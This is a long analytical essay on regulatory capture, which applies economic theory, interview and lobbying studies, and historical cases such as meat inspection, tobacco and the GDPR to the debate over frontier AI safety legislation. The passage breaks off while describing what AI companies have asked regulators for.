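# Regulatory capture in AI safety governance: equal rules, independent auditors and preemption of consumer protection

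## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

Regulatory capture happens when industry influence turns a rule or a regulator from serving the public interest to serving the industry's. Scholars developed the idea from the history of American railways, trucking, airlines and banks. It now comes up throughout the debate over laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety law costs these companies money and limits what they can sell, but it may also help them by burdening their rivals more heavily or by heading off a stricter law.

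In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for rules on every frontier AI company in the United States. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* attacked the proposal as a gift to established firms. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety rules, and Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* treated that call as capture too. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told both companies to slow down without waiting for a law. If they did not, he wrote in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we’ll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raised the opposite suspicion, that Amodei hoped to head off government regulation while public pressure for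 it was growing.

Some critics said the request showed that the companies wanted burdensome rules, while others said the same request showed that they wanted to escape them. Both charges depend on the companies' motives. Deciding between them requires a definition of regulatory capture that includes a test for it, which researchers took about forty years to produce.

### From Stigler to a standard of proof

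The modern theory begins with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

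Stigler started from the power to coerce, which the state has and no company shares. An industry might use that power to obtain a cash subsidy, keep out new rivals, hamper substitutes for its product, or fix prices. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who will want a share of it. Stigler thought this was why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy, which they would have had to split with every new refinery. He therefore expected every industry with enough political strength to seek control over entry to its market.

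Voters allow this because each loses very little from any single favour and has little reason to study it. The industry gains a great deal and can offer a political party votes and money. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect somebody else.

Stigler looked for evidence in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. He predicted higher limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railway journeys were long (trucks competed poorly over distance), and where roads were good. All three factors had an effect in the predicted direction, and together they accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These statistics are less decisive than they look because, as Stigler acknowledged,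 concern for the public's roads would also produce higher limits where the roads were better. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more telling. Both states allowed a truck serving a single railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited a truck running between two or more stations, in competition with the railway, to 7,000.

He recognised that political favours sometimes go to smaller firms, which carry more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

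The weak point in Stigler's argument is that it infers a policy's purposes from its effects. In a later note he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years after Stigler's article listed overclaiming first among its faults. The argument is still in use. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Stigler in arguing that laws written specially for AI will entrench the big technology companies, and that legislators should mostly leave AI to the general law of contract, fraud and injury.

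Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole described a different mechanism in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress knows less than a regulated firm about the firm's costs and relies on an agency to find out. If the agency learns that the firm could produce more cheaply than it admits, the firm gains by getting the agency to keep quiet. Congress can reduce that gain by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and letting it keep less of any saving, which economists call a low-powered incentive scheme, but this also gives the firm less reason to be efficient. An interest group has more power in this model when it wants Congress to stay uninformed than when it wants Congress informed. The working-paper version rejected the view that regulation simply goes to whichever group will pay most for it.

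Neither theory tells an observer how to recognise capture in a particular case. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out to supply that. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation, in the text of the law or in its application, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should then show three things:

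1. an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most accusations of capture don't establish the third element, that the company helped bring about the rule. Showing that a company wanted a bad rule isn't enough, because it may have played no part in getting it. Showing that the company benefited isn't enough either, because companies also profit from regulators' mistakes, from coincidence, and from rules that serve the public well. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it would come round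 to the railways' view. The letter shows that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, not that capture occurred, though later writers repeatedly quoted it as proof.

The test is strict, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. Companies seldom publish their reasons for wanting a rule changed, so an accusation can fail the test and still be true.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence has made a rule worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter thought that most, perhaps all, regulatory systems suffer from weak capture, and suspected that strong capture is far less common. Evidence of capture is therefore a weaker reason to abolish a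 rule than Stigler's followers often assume. Because the distinction depends on whether the public gains on balance, even a rule that an industry obtained entirely for its own ends could count as only weakly captured.

Finally, industry can seek either more regulation or less. Stigler was concerned with entry-barrier capture, in which regulation shields incumbents (firms already established in a market) from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule weakened, left unenforced or removed. They expect companies to unite more easily behind corrosive capture, because lighter rules can benefit a whole industry while entry barriers divide its members. The two suspicions about Amodei's essay correspond to these two forms.

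### Lobbying, expertise and useful rules

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and it amounts to capture only if it succeeds at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cédric O, a former senior French official and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements. His intent and actions are clear, but showing capture would also require evidence that his lobbying changed the law and that the change harmed the public.

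Relying on an industry's knowledge is hard to separate from capture because the people who have the knowledge often also have a stake in the rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange was represented by former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and who mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. A legislature that refuses such help will write worse rules, especially in a field like AI, where companies hold much of the expertise. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this reliance becomes capture only when the industry uses it to shift a rule against the public interest.

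Some good rules happen to favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder restatement of Stigler, which focuses on such rules. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 likewise drove many smaller banks out of business. Peltzman counts this as a loss of competition even where the rule does more good than harm. That loss is a reason to design the rule carefully, but it is not by itself evidence that the large firms arranged the rule.

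Three cases show how the test works. The first is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into American air travel. Stigler noted that by 1971 it had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics argued that travellers were badly served, and a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the closest any American case comes to full proof of capture. Even so, they find the evidence on the test's third point elusive, because nobody has firmly shown how far the airlines' own efforts caused the board's policy.

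In the second case, by contrast, two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite the rulings in their account of corrosive capture. The policy shift is documented. To prove capture, a critic would also have to show that the state laws had served borrowers better than the federal regime did. The critic would then need evidence that lenders worked to bring the rulings about, since an agency might also override state law to widen its own authority.

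The third case is a rule that large firms stopped opposing. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration limited the cotton dust that textile workers could breathe. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that the large firms, once they had paid to comply, no longer pressed for changes, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule may also last because Congress and the agencies find any change difficult, or because the public supports it. Viscusi's observation shows that the large firms benefited and had a likely motive for accepting the rule. It doesn't show that the rule moved away from the public interest or that the firms did anything beyond keeping quiet, so on that evidence the cotton dust standard is a health rule that also benefited large firms.

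### Industry influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues apply the idea to American policy on general-purpose AI. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because a single outcome is enough and it doesn't separately require proof of intent. It can therefore cover the slow influence of shared assumptions and friendships, which nobody may have planned, but it also makes capture harder to distinguish from an honest mistake by a legislator who listened to the wrong people.

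Kevin Wei conducted 17 semi-structured interviews (a fixed set of topics, with room to follow up) in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or other researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four European and British experts. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

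| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, for example by presenting regulation as a way to lose to China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels, pressure through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power influence what universities study | 10 |
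| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their systems or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to the technical or social standing of executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which influences policymakers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, but also speaking invitations and prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of bodies that write technical standards | 1 |
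| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

These figures show which channels a small group of outsiders considered important when shown the researchers' own list. They do not measure how much any channel changed a law. There is some independent support for the figure on advocacy. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023.

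Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. Their main fear was corrosive capture, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One doubted companies were seeking such an advantage, because AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully. Another thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason had weakened by September 2026, when Sacks could point to the market share and revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic as signs of a duopoly.

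The interviews also show that the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test will be hard to apply in this field. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first can therefore disagree about whether the same amendment is a case of capture.

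Much advocacy happens in private and leaves little trace, but written comments to federal agencies are easier to study. An agency publishes a proposed rule or a set of questions, anyone may reply, and the agency must consider the replies before making a final rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 of these proposals and requests from 10 federal agencies. All 40 were closely related to AI and were followed by some government response. From 13,698 comments, they removed those shorter than two pages, mass-campaign duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited and tested its output against a hand-annotated set. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

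The researchers were looking for information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the technical material they supply. Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as company comments of the same length, whereas information capture would predict that companies cite the most. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so counting the two separately somewhat understates what industry as a whole submitted to regulators.

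More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. If a few organisations are narrowing the evidence that regulators see, they are not all from industry.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the information-capture theory. That conclusion is fair but limited, because citations are a poor measure of the problem that worried Laffont and Tirole. A company describing the behaviour of its own unreleased model doesn't need to cite anybody, and the regulator may have no other source. The team also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions. Because many of the 40 proceedings never led to a regulation, the team could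 not test whether any of the cited evidence changed one.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would set national safety rules for advanced AI. A law of this kind could raise barriers to new developers and weaken protection by overriding stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill by 1 December 2026. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering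 going ahead without him. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the act unless the outgoing Congress passes it first.

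## How safety rules can favour large firms, and when they have

A safety rule can keep newcomers out of a market even if it doesn't single them out. Some of the costs of obeying a rule grow with a firm's output, such as the cost of putting a warning label on every package. Others are fixed compliance costs, which hardly change with the size of the firm, such as paying for a lawyer to read the rule, a testing laboratory and a yearly report to the regulator. In ProMarket, the economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger give the example of a $500,000 bill for compliance staff, which can bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but hardly affects one that earns $200 billion. If the small company closes, some of its customers will go to the large one.

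The large company also has to pay to comply, so it gains only if the extra customers are worth more than that cost. A simple market model shows when that happens and what everyone else loses.

### A worked example

Two firms sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit to make. The market price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its profit given the other's output, which economists call Cournot competition. If its rival makes q units, a firm does best by making half of 90 − q, so both firms are doing their best only when each makes 30. The price is then 40, and each firm makes a profit of 30 a unit, or 900 in total. A single firm in this market would make 45 units, charge 55 and earn a profit of 2,025.

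Now the government introduces a safety rule that costs every firm in the market a fixed amount, F. If both firms stay, neither has a reason to change what it makes or charges, because F doesn't depend on output. The rule affects competition only if F is large enough to make one of them leave.

| Fixed cost F | Firms that can stay | Incumbent's profit | Effect on the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 900 | Two | 900 − F | Loses F |
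| 900 to 1,125 | One | 2,025 − F | Gains, because it earns more than 900 |
| 1,125 to 2,025 | One | 2,025 − F | Survives, but earns less than 900 |
| Above 2,025 | None | 0 | Loses everything |

The incumbent therefore wants the rule only within a fairly narrow range of costs. At F = 1,000 it earns 1,025, which is 125 more than before. Its customers now pay 55 instead of 40. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5. Total surplus, which adds the firms' profits, falls from 3,600 to 2,037.5, a loss of 1,562.5. Of that loss, 1,000 is the cost of compliance and 562.5 comes from 15 units that are no longer made, although buyers valued each at more than 10.

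These figures exclude the benefit of safety. If the rule prevents harm worth 2,000, the public is better off by 437.5, even though a competitor has left the market. If it prevents harm worth only 1,000, the public is worse off by 562.5. The incumbent gains 125 in both cases, so its gain doesn't show whether the rule is worth having.

A cheaper rule that kept both firms in business would not necessarily produce a higher total surplus. At F = 800, buyers keep their 1,800, but total surplus falls by the 1,600 that the two firms together spend on compliance. Anyone who prefers the cheaper rule either gives more weight to buyers than to shareholders or expects competition to bring benefits that the model leaves out, such as new products.

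The two firms are identical, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them leaves. The newcomer is more likely to leave if it has yet to enter, or if it has less money to survive a period of losses. The incumbent may also have paid for its safety work before the government acted. If so, the rule costs it nothing more, and its yearly earnings rise from 900 to 2,025 for any F that keeps the newcomer out. A firm that already does what a rule would require can therefore gain much more than 125 from the rule.

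### Raising rivals' costs

A fixed cost helps the incumbent in this example only by removing its rival. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a firm can also profit while its rivals stay in business. They were writing about antitrust law, where a long-standing concern was predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up, in the hope of uncertain profits later. Raising a rival's costs avoids that initial loss, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output straight away and the price rises. Salop and Scheffman included product standards and other government regulations among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and observed that a mandatory standard may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the firm that benefits.

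In the same two-firm market, suppose a rule adds 9 to the newcomer's cost per unit and nothing to the incumbent's. The newcomer cuts its output from 30 to 24, the incumbent expands from 30 to 33, and the price rises from 40 to 43. The incumbent's profit rises from 900 to 1,089, while the newcomer stays in the market and earns 576. If the rule also raises the incumbent's unit cost, the incumbent gains only when the newcomer's unit cost rises by more than twice as much. A rule that adds the same amount to both firms' unit costs reduces both firms' profits.

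Salop and Scheffman's own model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms that accept it. The dominant firm gains if the price at its original output rises by more than its own average cost. That is sure to happen when

A ÷ M < 1 ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

where A is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, M is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and s is the dominant firm's market share. The two elasticities, d and f, measure how strongly buyers and fringe firms respond to price. If both equal 1 and the dominant firm has half the market, the right-hand side is one third, so the rivals' costs must rise by more than three times its own. With 90 percent of the market, the multiple is eleven. A firm that already has nearly all the customers gains little from weakening the few competitors it has left, unless the rule is almost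 free for it. The multiple shrinks when buyers have few alternatives and keep buying as the price rises.

Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional literature, including Salop and Scheffman, concentrated on variable costs. A safety rule that raises the cost of each unit can raise prices even if every firm survives. A rule that imposes a fixed cost, such as a laboratory or a yearly audit, instead reduces competition when it leads a firm to close or not to start.

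### What firms of different sizes pay

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang estimated the share of firms' wage bills that goes to compliance work, using data on the occupations in American workplaces and the tasks each involves. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47 percent above the share in the smallest firms. Fortune (2024) reported that these mid-sized firms also spend about 18 percent more per employee on compliance than large ones. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, the smallest firms would spend the largest share of their payroll on them, and the share would fall steadily as firms grew.

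Fortune's explanation combines two effects. Many rules exempt small firms, which makes it easier to start a business, but a firm that outgrows the exemption faces a sharp increase in requirements. Large firms can spread the cost of specialists and reporting systems over many workers. Mid-sized firms have lost the exemption but are not yet large enough to spread these costs as widely.

In a version of the study, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimate that compliance took up a modest share of the average firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014, between 1.34 and 3.33 percent. Across the economy, this came to $239 billion in 2014 alone. These figures cover only labour, so they omit new equipment and changes to products. They also omit work sent to outside lawyers and accountants, though in industry surveys cited in the paper, outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in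 finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

This evidence weakens the common claim that regulation always weighs most heavily on the smallest firms. It does less to ease the worry that regulation protects incumbents, since a firm with 500 employees is more likely than a firm with five to take customers from a market leader. The data also cover only existing firms, so they miss companies whose founders gave up when they saw the cost of compliance. Because Trebbi and his colleagues add up the effects of all regulation, the burden of a single safety rule could vary with firm size much more or much less than their totals do.

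### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that would profit from a rule still needs a legislature to pass it, and voters are unlikely to support a rule just because it helps the firm against its competitors. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how firms get round this problem. He had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed proposed regulations, in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew it, and more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

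Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also wanted them, because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason to vote for laws that also profited the bootleggers. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the "solution" to a serious public concern could also move money from one group to another.

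Yandle also offered an explanation of why regulators go along. Officials want to avoid mistakes, enforcement work and trouble with legislators. A simple rule that applies identically to everyone reduces the risk of mistakes and the work of enforcement. He remarked that such rules have "a false ring of fairness", since identical duties can weigh very differently on different firms.

The theory helps to explain why a costly rule passes and lasts, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. Alcohol may do the harm that the Baptists say it does, whoever else profits from Sunday closing. The theory is also easy to apply to almost any rule after the fact, because the two groups don't have to cooperate, or even know of each other, for it to fit. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude". He also expected these coalitions to break up when circumstances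 changed. For example, technology could make a protected business obsolete, as microwave and satellite links had done to the wired telephone system of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly.

### Which firms lobby for stricter rules

Yandle relied on what he had seen in government. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) attempts a quantitative analysis, starting from a model in which firms of differing productivity sell in a market and a government sets one rule for all of them to reduce a harm their products cause. To represent lobbying, the government gives extra weight to the profits of either large or small firms. When the rule mainly raises fixed costs, the least productive firms close and the largest survivors gain, so large firms lobby for strictness. A government that favours them may then set a stricter rule than consumers' welfare alone would justify. When the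 rule raises only the cost of each unit, no firm gains and none lobbies for it.

To test the model, they used the reports that US law requires lobbyists to file. They started with almost 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020, kept those on relevant kinds of regulation, and matched them to financial data on listed companies, which left 127,850. The reports have no field for a firm's position, and searching the text for "support" and "oppose" often gives the wrong answer. For example, a company that supports a resolution to block a pollution rule is opposing regulation.

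So they read 3,086 reports themselves. Of those with a clear position, 1,434 favoured stricter rules and 387 opposed them. They then trained two computer classifiers on these readings and applied them to the remaining reports. The classifiers agreed with the hand coding 81 and 86 percent of the time.

Macedoni and Weinberger report in ProMarket that larger firms were more likely to support stricter regulation. Within the same industry and year, and holding a firm's capital constant, a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support it than one at the 25th. The link between size and support was stronger in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys. It held when they accounted for the possibilities that large firms lobby to shape the details, want to advertise their quality, or care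 about their reputation.

Companies with large physical investments and heavy debts tended to oppose stricter rules, whatever their size. A chemical company that has spent billions on specialised equipment may have to rebuild it when the rules change, while a company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply. Both results remain in a revised version of the paper, which is based on more than 20,000 reports (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026).

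The data may overstate companies' support for regulation. In the 2024 version, each classifier labelled as supportive about 97 percent of the reports to which it assigned a position, compared with 79 percent in the hand-coded sample. Macedoni and Weinberger checked a separate sample by hand and found no sign of systematic bias, but the gap is large. Companies also choose whether to state a position, and a company that backs a popular rule has more reason to do so than one that is fighting it. ExxonMobil, for example, was lobbying for stricter rules in every case where Macedoni and Weinberger could tell its position.

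The comparison between large and small firms also covers only listed companies, with average yearly sales of about $19 billion, so most of the "small" firms in it are not start-ups. It still shows that companies in the same industry often disagree about regulation and that the bigger ones are more willing to accept it. Macedoni and Weinberger also found more business closures in industries where regulation grew, with small firms accounting for all of the increase, though they do not claim this proves that regulation caused the closures.

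### Meat inspection, 1891 to 1929

In the best-documented historical case, large firms were at first the targets of safety rules. In the 1870s and 1880s three Chicago meatpackers, Armour, Swift and Morris, learned to slaughter cattle on a disassembly line and ship the beef in refrigerated railway cars. Their opponents called them the Beef Trust. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the first federal meat inspection law and the antitrust law of 1890 partly to the fears of local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and of farmers who had to sell to the packers.

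These smaller businesses also made health arguments. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that out-of-state animals be inspected alive, which would have shut out beef from cattle slaughtered in Chicago. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, counts this as an attempt to win a privilege using public health as a pretext. If these safety laws had lasted, they would have protected small incumbents from a large newcomer with lower prices.

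The Chicago packers came to support federal inspection because they wanted to export meat. Germany and other European countries had banned American pork over fears of disease, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. A government stamp could reopen those markets. The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 required inspection for exports and offered it for meat crossing state lines, at the taxpayer's expense. Most of the inspectors went to the larger plants, which could then charge slightly more for their meat. But the packers soon found that inspectors condemned diseased carcasses in their plants, while smaller firms without inspectors could sell whatever meat they liked.

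Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. In May the Senate passed a bill by Albert Beveridge of Indiana that would have made inspection compulsory for interstate trade and charged the packers for it. The packers went to the House Committee on Agriculture, which two of their allies controlled, and helped to draft a replacement in which the Treasury paid. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told the committee that the packers would accept any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them", and complained that uninspected rivals had "a tremendous advantage". The Senate gave way in June. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 made inspection compulsory for interstate as well as export trade, set sanitary standards, and funded inspection with taxpayers' money.

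Public funding of inspectors helped large packers more than small ones, although a fee would have taken a larger share of small packers' income. This was because there was not enough money to inspect every plant. When the Department of Agriculture thought a firm too small to justify an inspector, it made the firm stop selling across state lines. Small packers that did get inspectors had to rebuild their premises to meet standards that the modern Chicago plants already nearly met, and they now also lost any meat that was condemned.

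According to Newman, the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Over the same years, Armour's profits rose from 6 to over 9 percent of its net worth. The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, although the First World War multiplied American meat exports in between. The industry estimated that the law had added three to five cents a pound, or about a quarter, to the price of meat, but it had an interest in blaming the law. None of these comparisons separates the effect of inspection from that of refrigeration and scale.

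Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry acted, and that evidence is unusually strong here. The packers' allies rewrote the bill, and the packers obtained the funding they had asked for. The historian Gabriel Kolko claimed in 1963 that the packers sought inspection to create a government-enforced cartel. Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and a critic of the law, found no evidence that they ever had this aim. In his account, they were reacting to other people's proposals throughout.

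The harm to the public is harder to establish. Newman argues that cooking made most diseased meat safe and that better technology would have reduced the danger without a law, but he concedes that federal regulation improved meat quality. *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) describes a more serious threat, the spread of tuberculosis from cattle to people around 1900. Early efforts by states and private firms often increased the incentive to sell infected animals across state lines, and one dealer exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the federal rules in this case arose from genuine health concerns. If they are right about the scale of the danger, the 1906 act looks like weak capture, in which a law is useful but the leading firms shift its costs onto the Treasury and their smaller competitors.

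The later campaign against the disease was a safety measure that large firms wanted but that did not entrench them. In the late 1910s Wilson led lobbying to let the federal Bureau of Animal Industry destroy infected cattle on farms. The packers would then have fewer carcasses condemned in their own plants, and farmers and taxpayers would bear the cost. The bureau carried out the campaign in the 1920s and 1930s, compensating the owners with public money, and the disease became much less common. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, discuss a history in which Olmstead and Rhode credit the bureau with eradicating devastating animal diseases and improving human health.

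Meanwhile the big packers' share of inspected slaughter fell from 69 percent in 1919 to 58 percent in 1929. Refrigerated trucks let competitors slaughter animals near the farm, and grocery chains bought directly from small packers. A government settlement in 1920 also barred the big packers from retailing. Inspection remained compulsory throughout this period but did not prevent the decline in their share.

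### Tobacco

In 2009 the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over the manufacture and marketing of tobacco. Macedoni and Weinberger describe the contest over the bill in ProMarket. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest company in the market, was the bill's loudest supporter in the industry. Its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill hardest, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law required testing and reporting, and it restricted advertising. Philip Morris could spread the cost of testing and reporting over far more cigarettes than the makers of discount brands could. The limits on advertising may also have helped it, because a brand that every smoker knows needs less advertising than a lesser-known one.

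This is close to a pure case of bootleggers and Baptists, with health campaigners and the market leader behind the same bill. It also shows why a loss of competition is an awkward measure of harm. In the worked example, one firm's exit raised the price and cut sales from 60 units to 45, which was treated as a loss to buyers. For a product that kills many of its users, fewer sales at a higher price may be part of the benefit. The ProMarket account establishes who lobbied and why Philip Morris could expect to gain, but it gives no market shares from before and after the law, so it does not show whether the company gained the advantage it could expect.

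### Data privacy

Researchers have measured the effects of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) much more closely. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. It protects privacy rather than physical safety, but it creates the same kinds of fixed cost, such as legal advice, record-keeping and redesigned software.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that supplied services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for users in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative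 to other vendors. The law arguably intended websites to share data with fewer companies, so the same decisions that improved privacy also reduced competition. Both effects had faded across the whole market by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would cut the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. Much of that loss comes from apps that were never launched, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, and fewer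 launches mean fewer successes. The estimate leaves out whatever people gain from better privacy, so it doesn't settle whether the law was worth it. Neither study examines who lobbied for the GDPR, and the advantage that Google and Facebook gained in 2018 could have been a side effect of a law that neither company wanted.

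## Are AI companies that ask for safety rules seeking capture?

Some companies that might gain from regulation of advanced AI have publicly asked for it, and critics treat this as evidence of capture. They argue that leading developers want rules because rules would impose fixed costs or slow the whole industry. Either effect would give the leaders an advantage, especially over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. The critics conclude that the talk of safety serves a commercial end. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it benefits.

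### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic began asking for stricter rules in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company had mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that disclosure was no longer enough, citing the disruption that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had caused in cybersecurity. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

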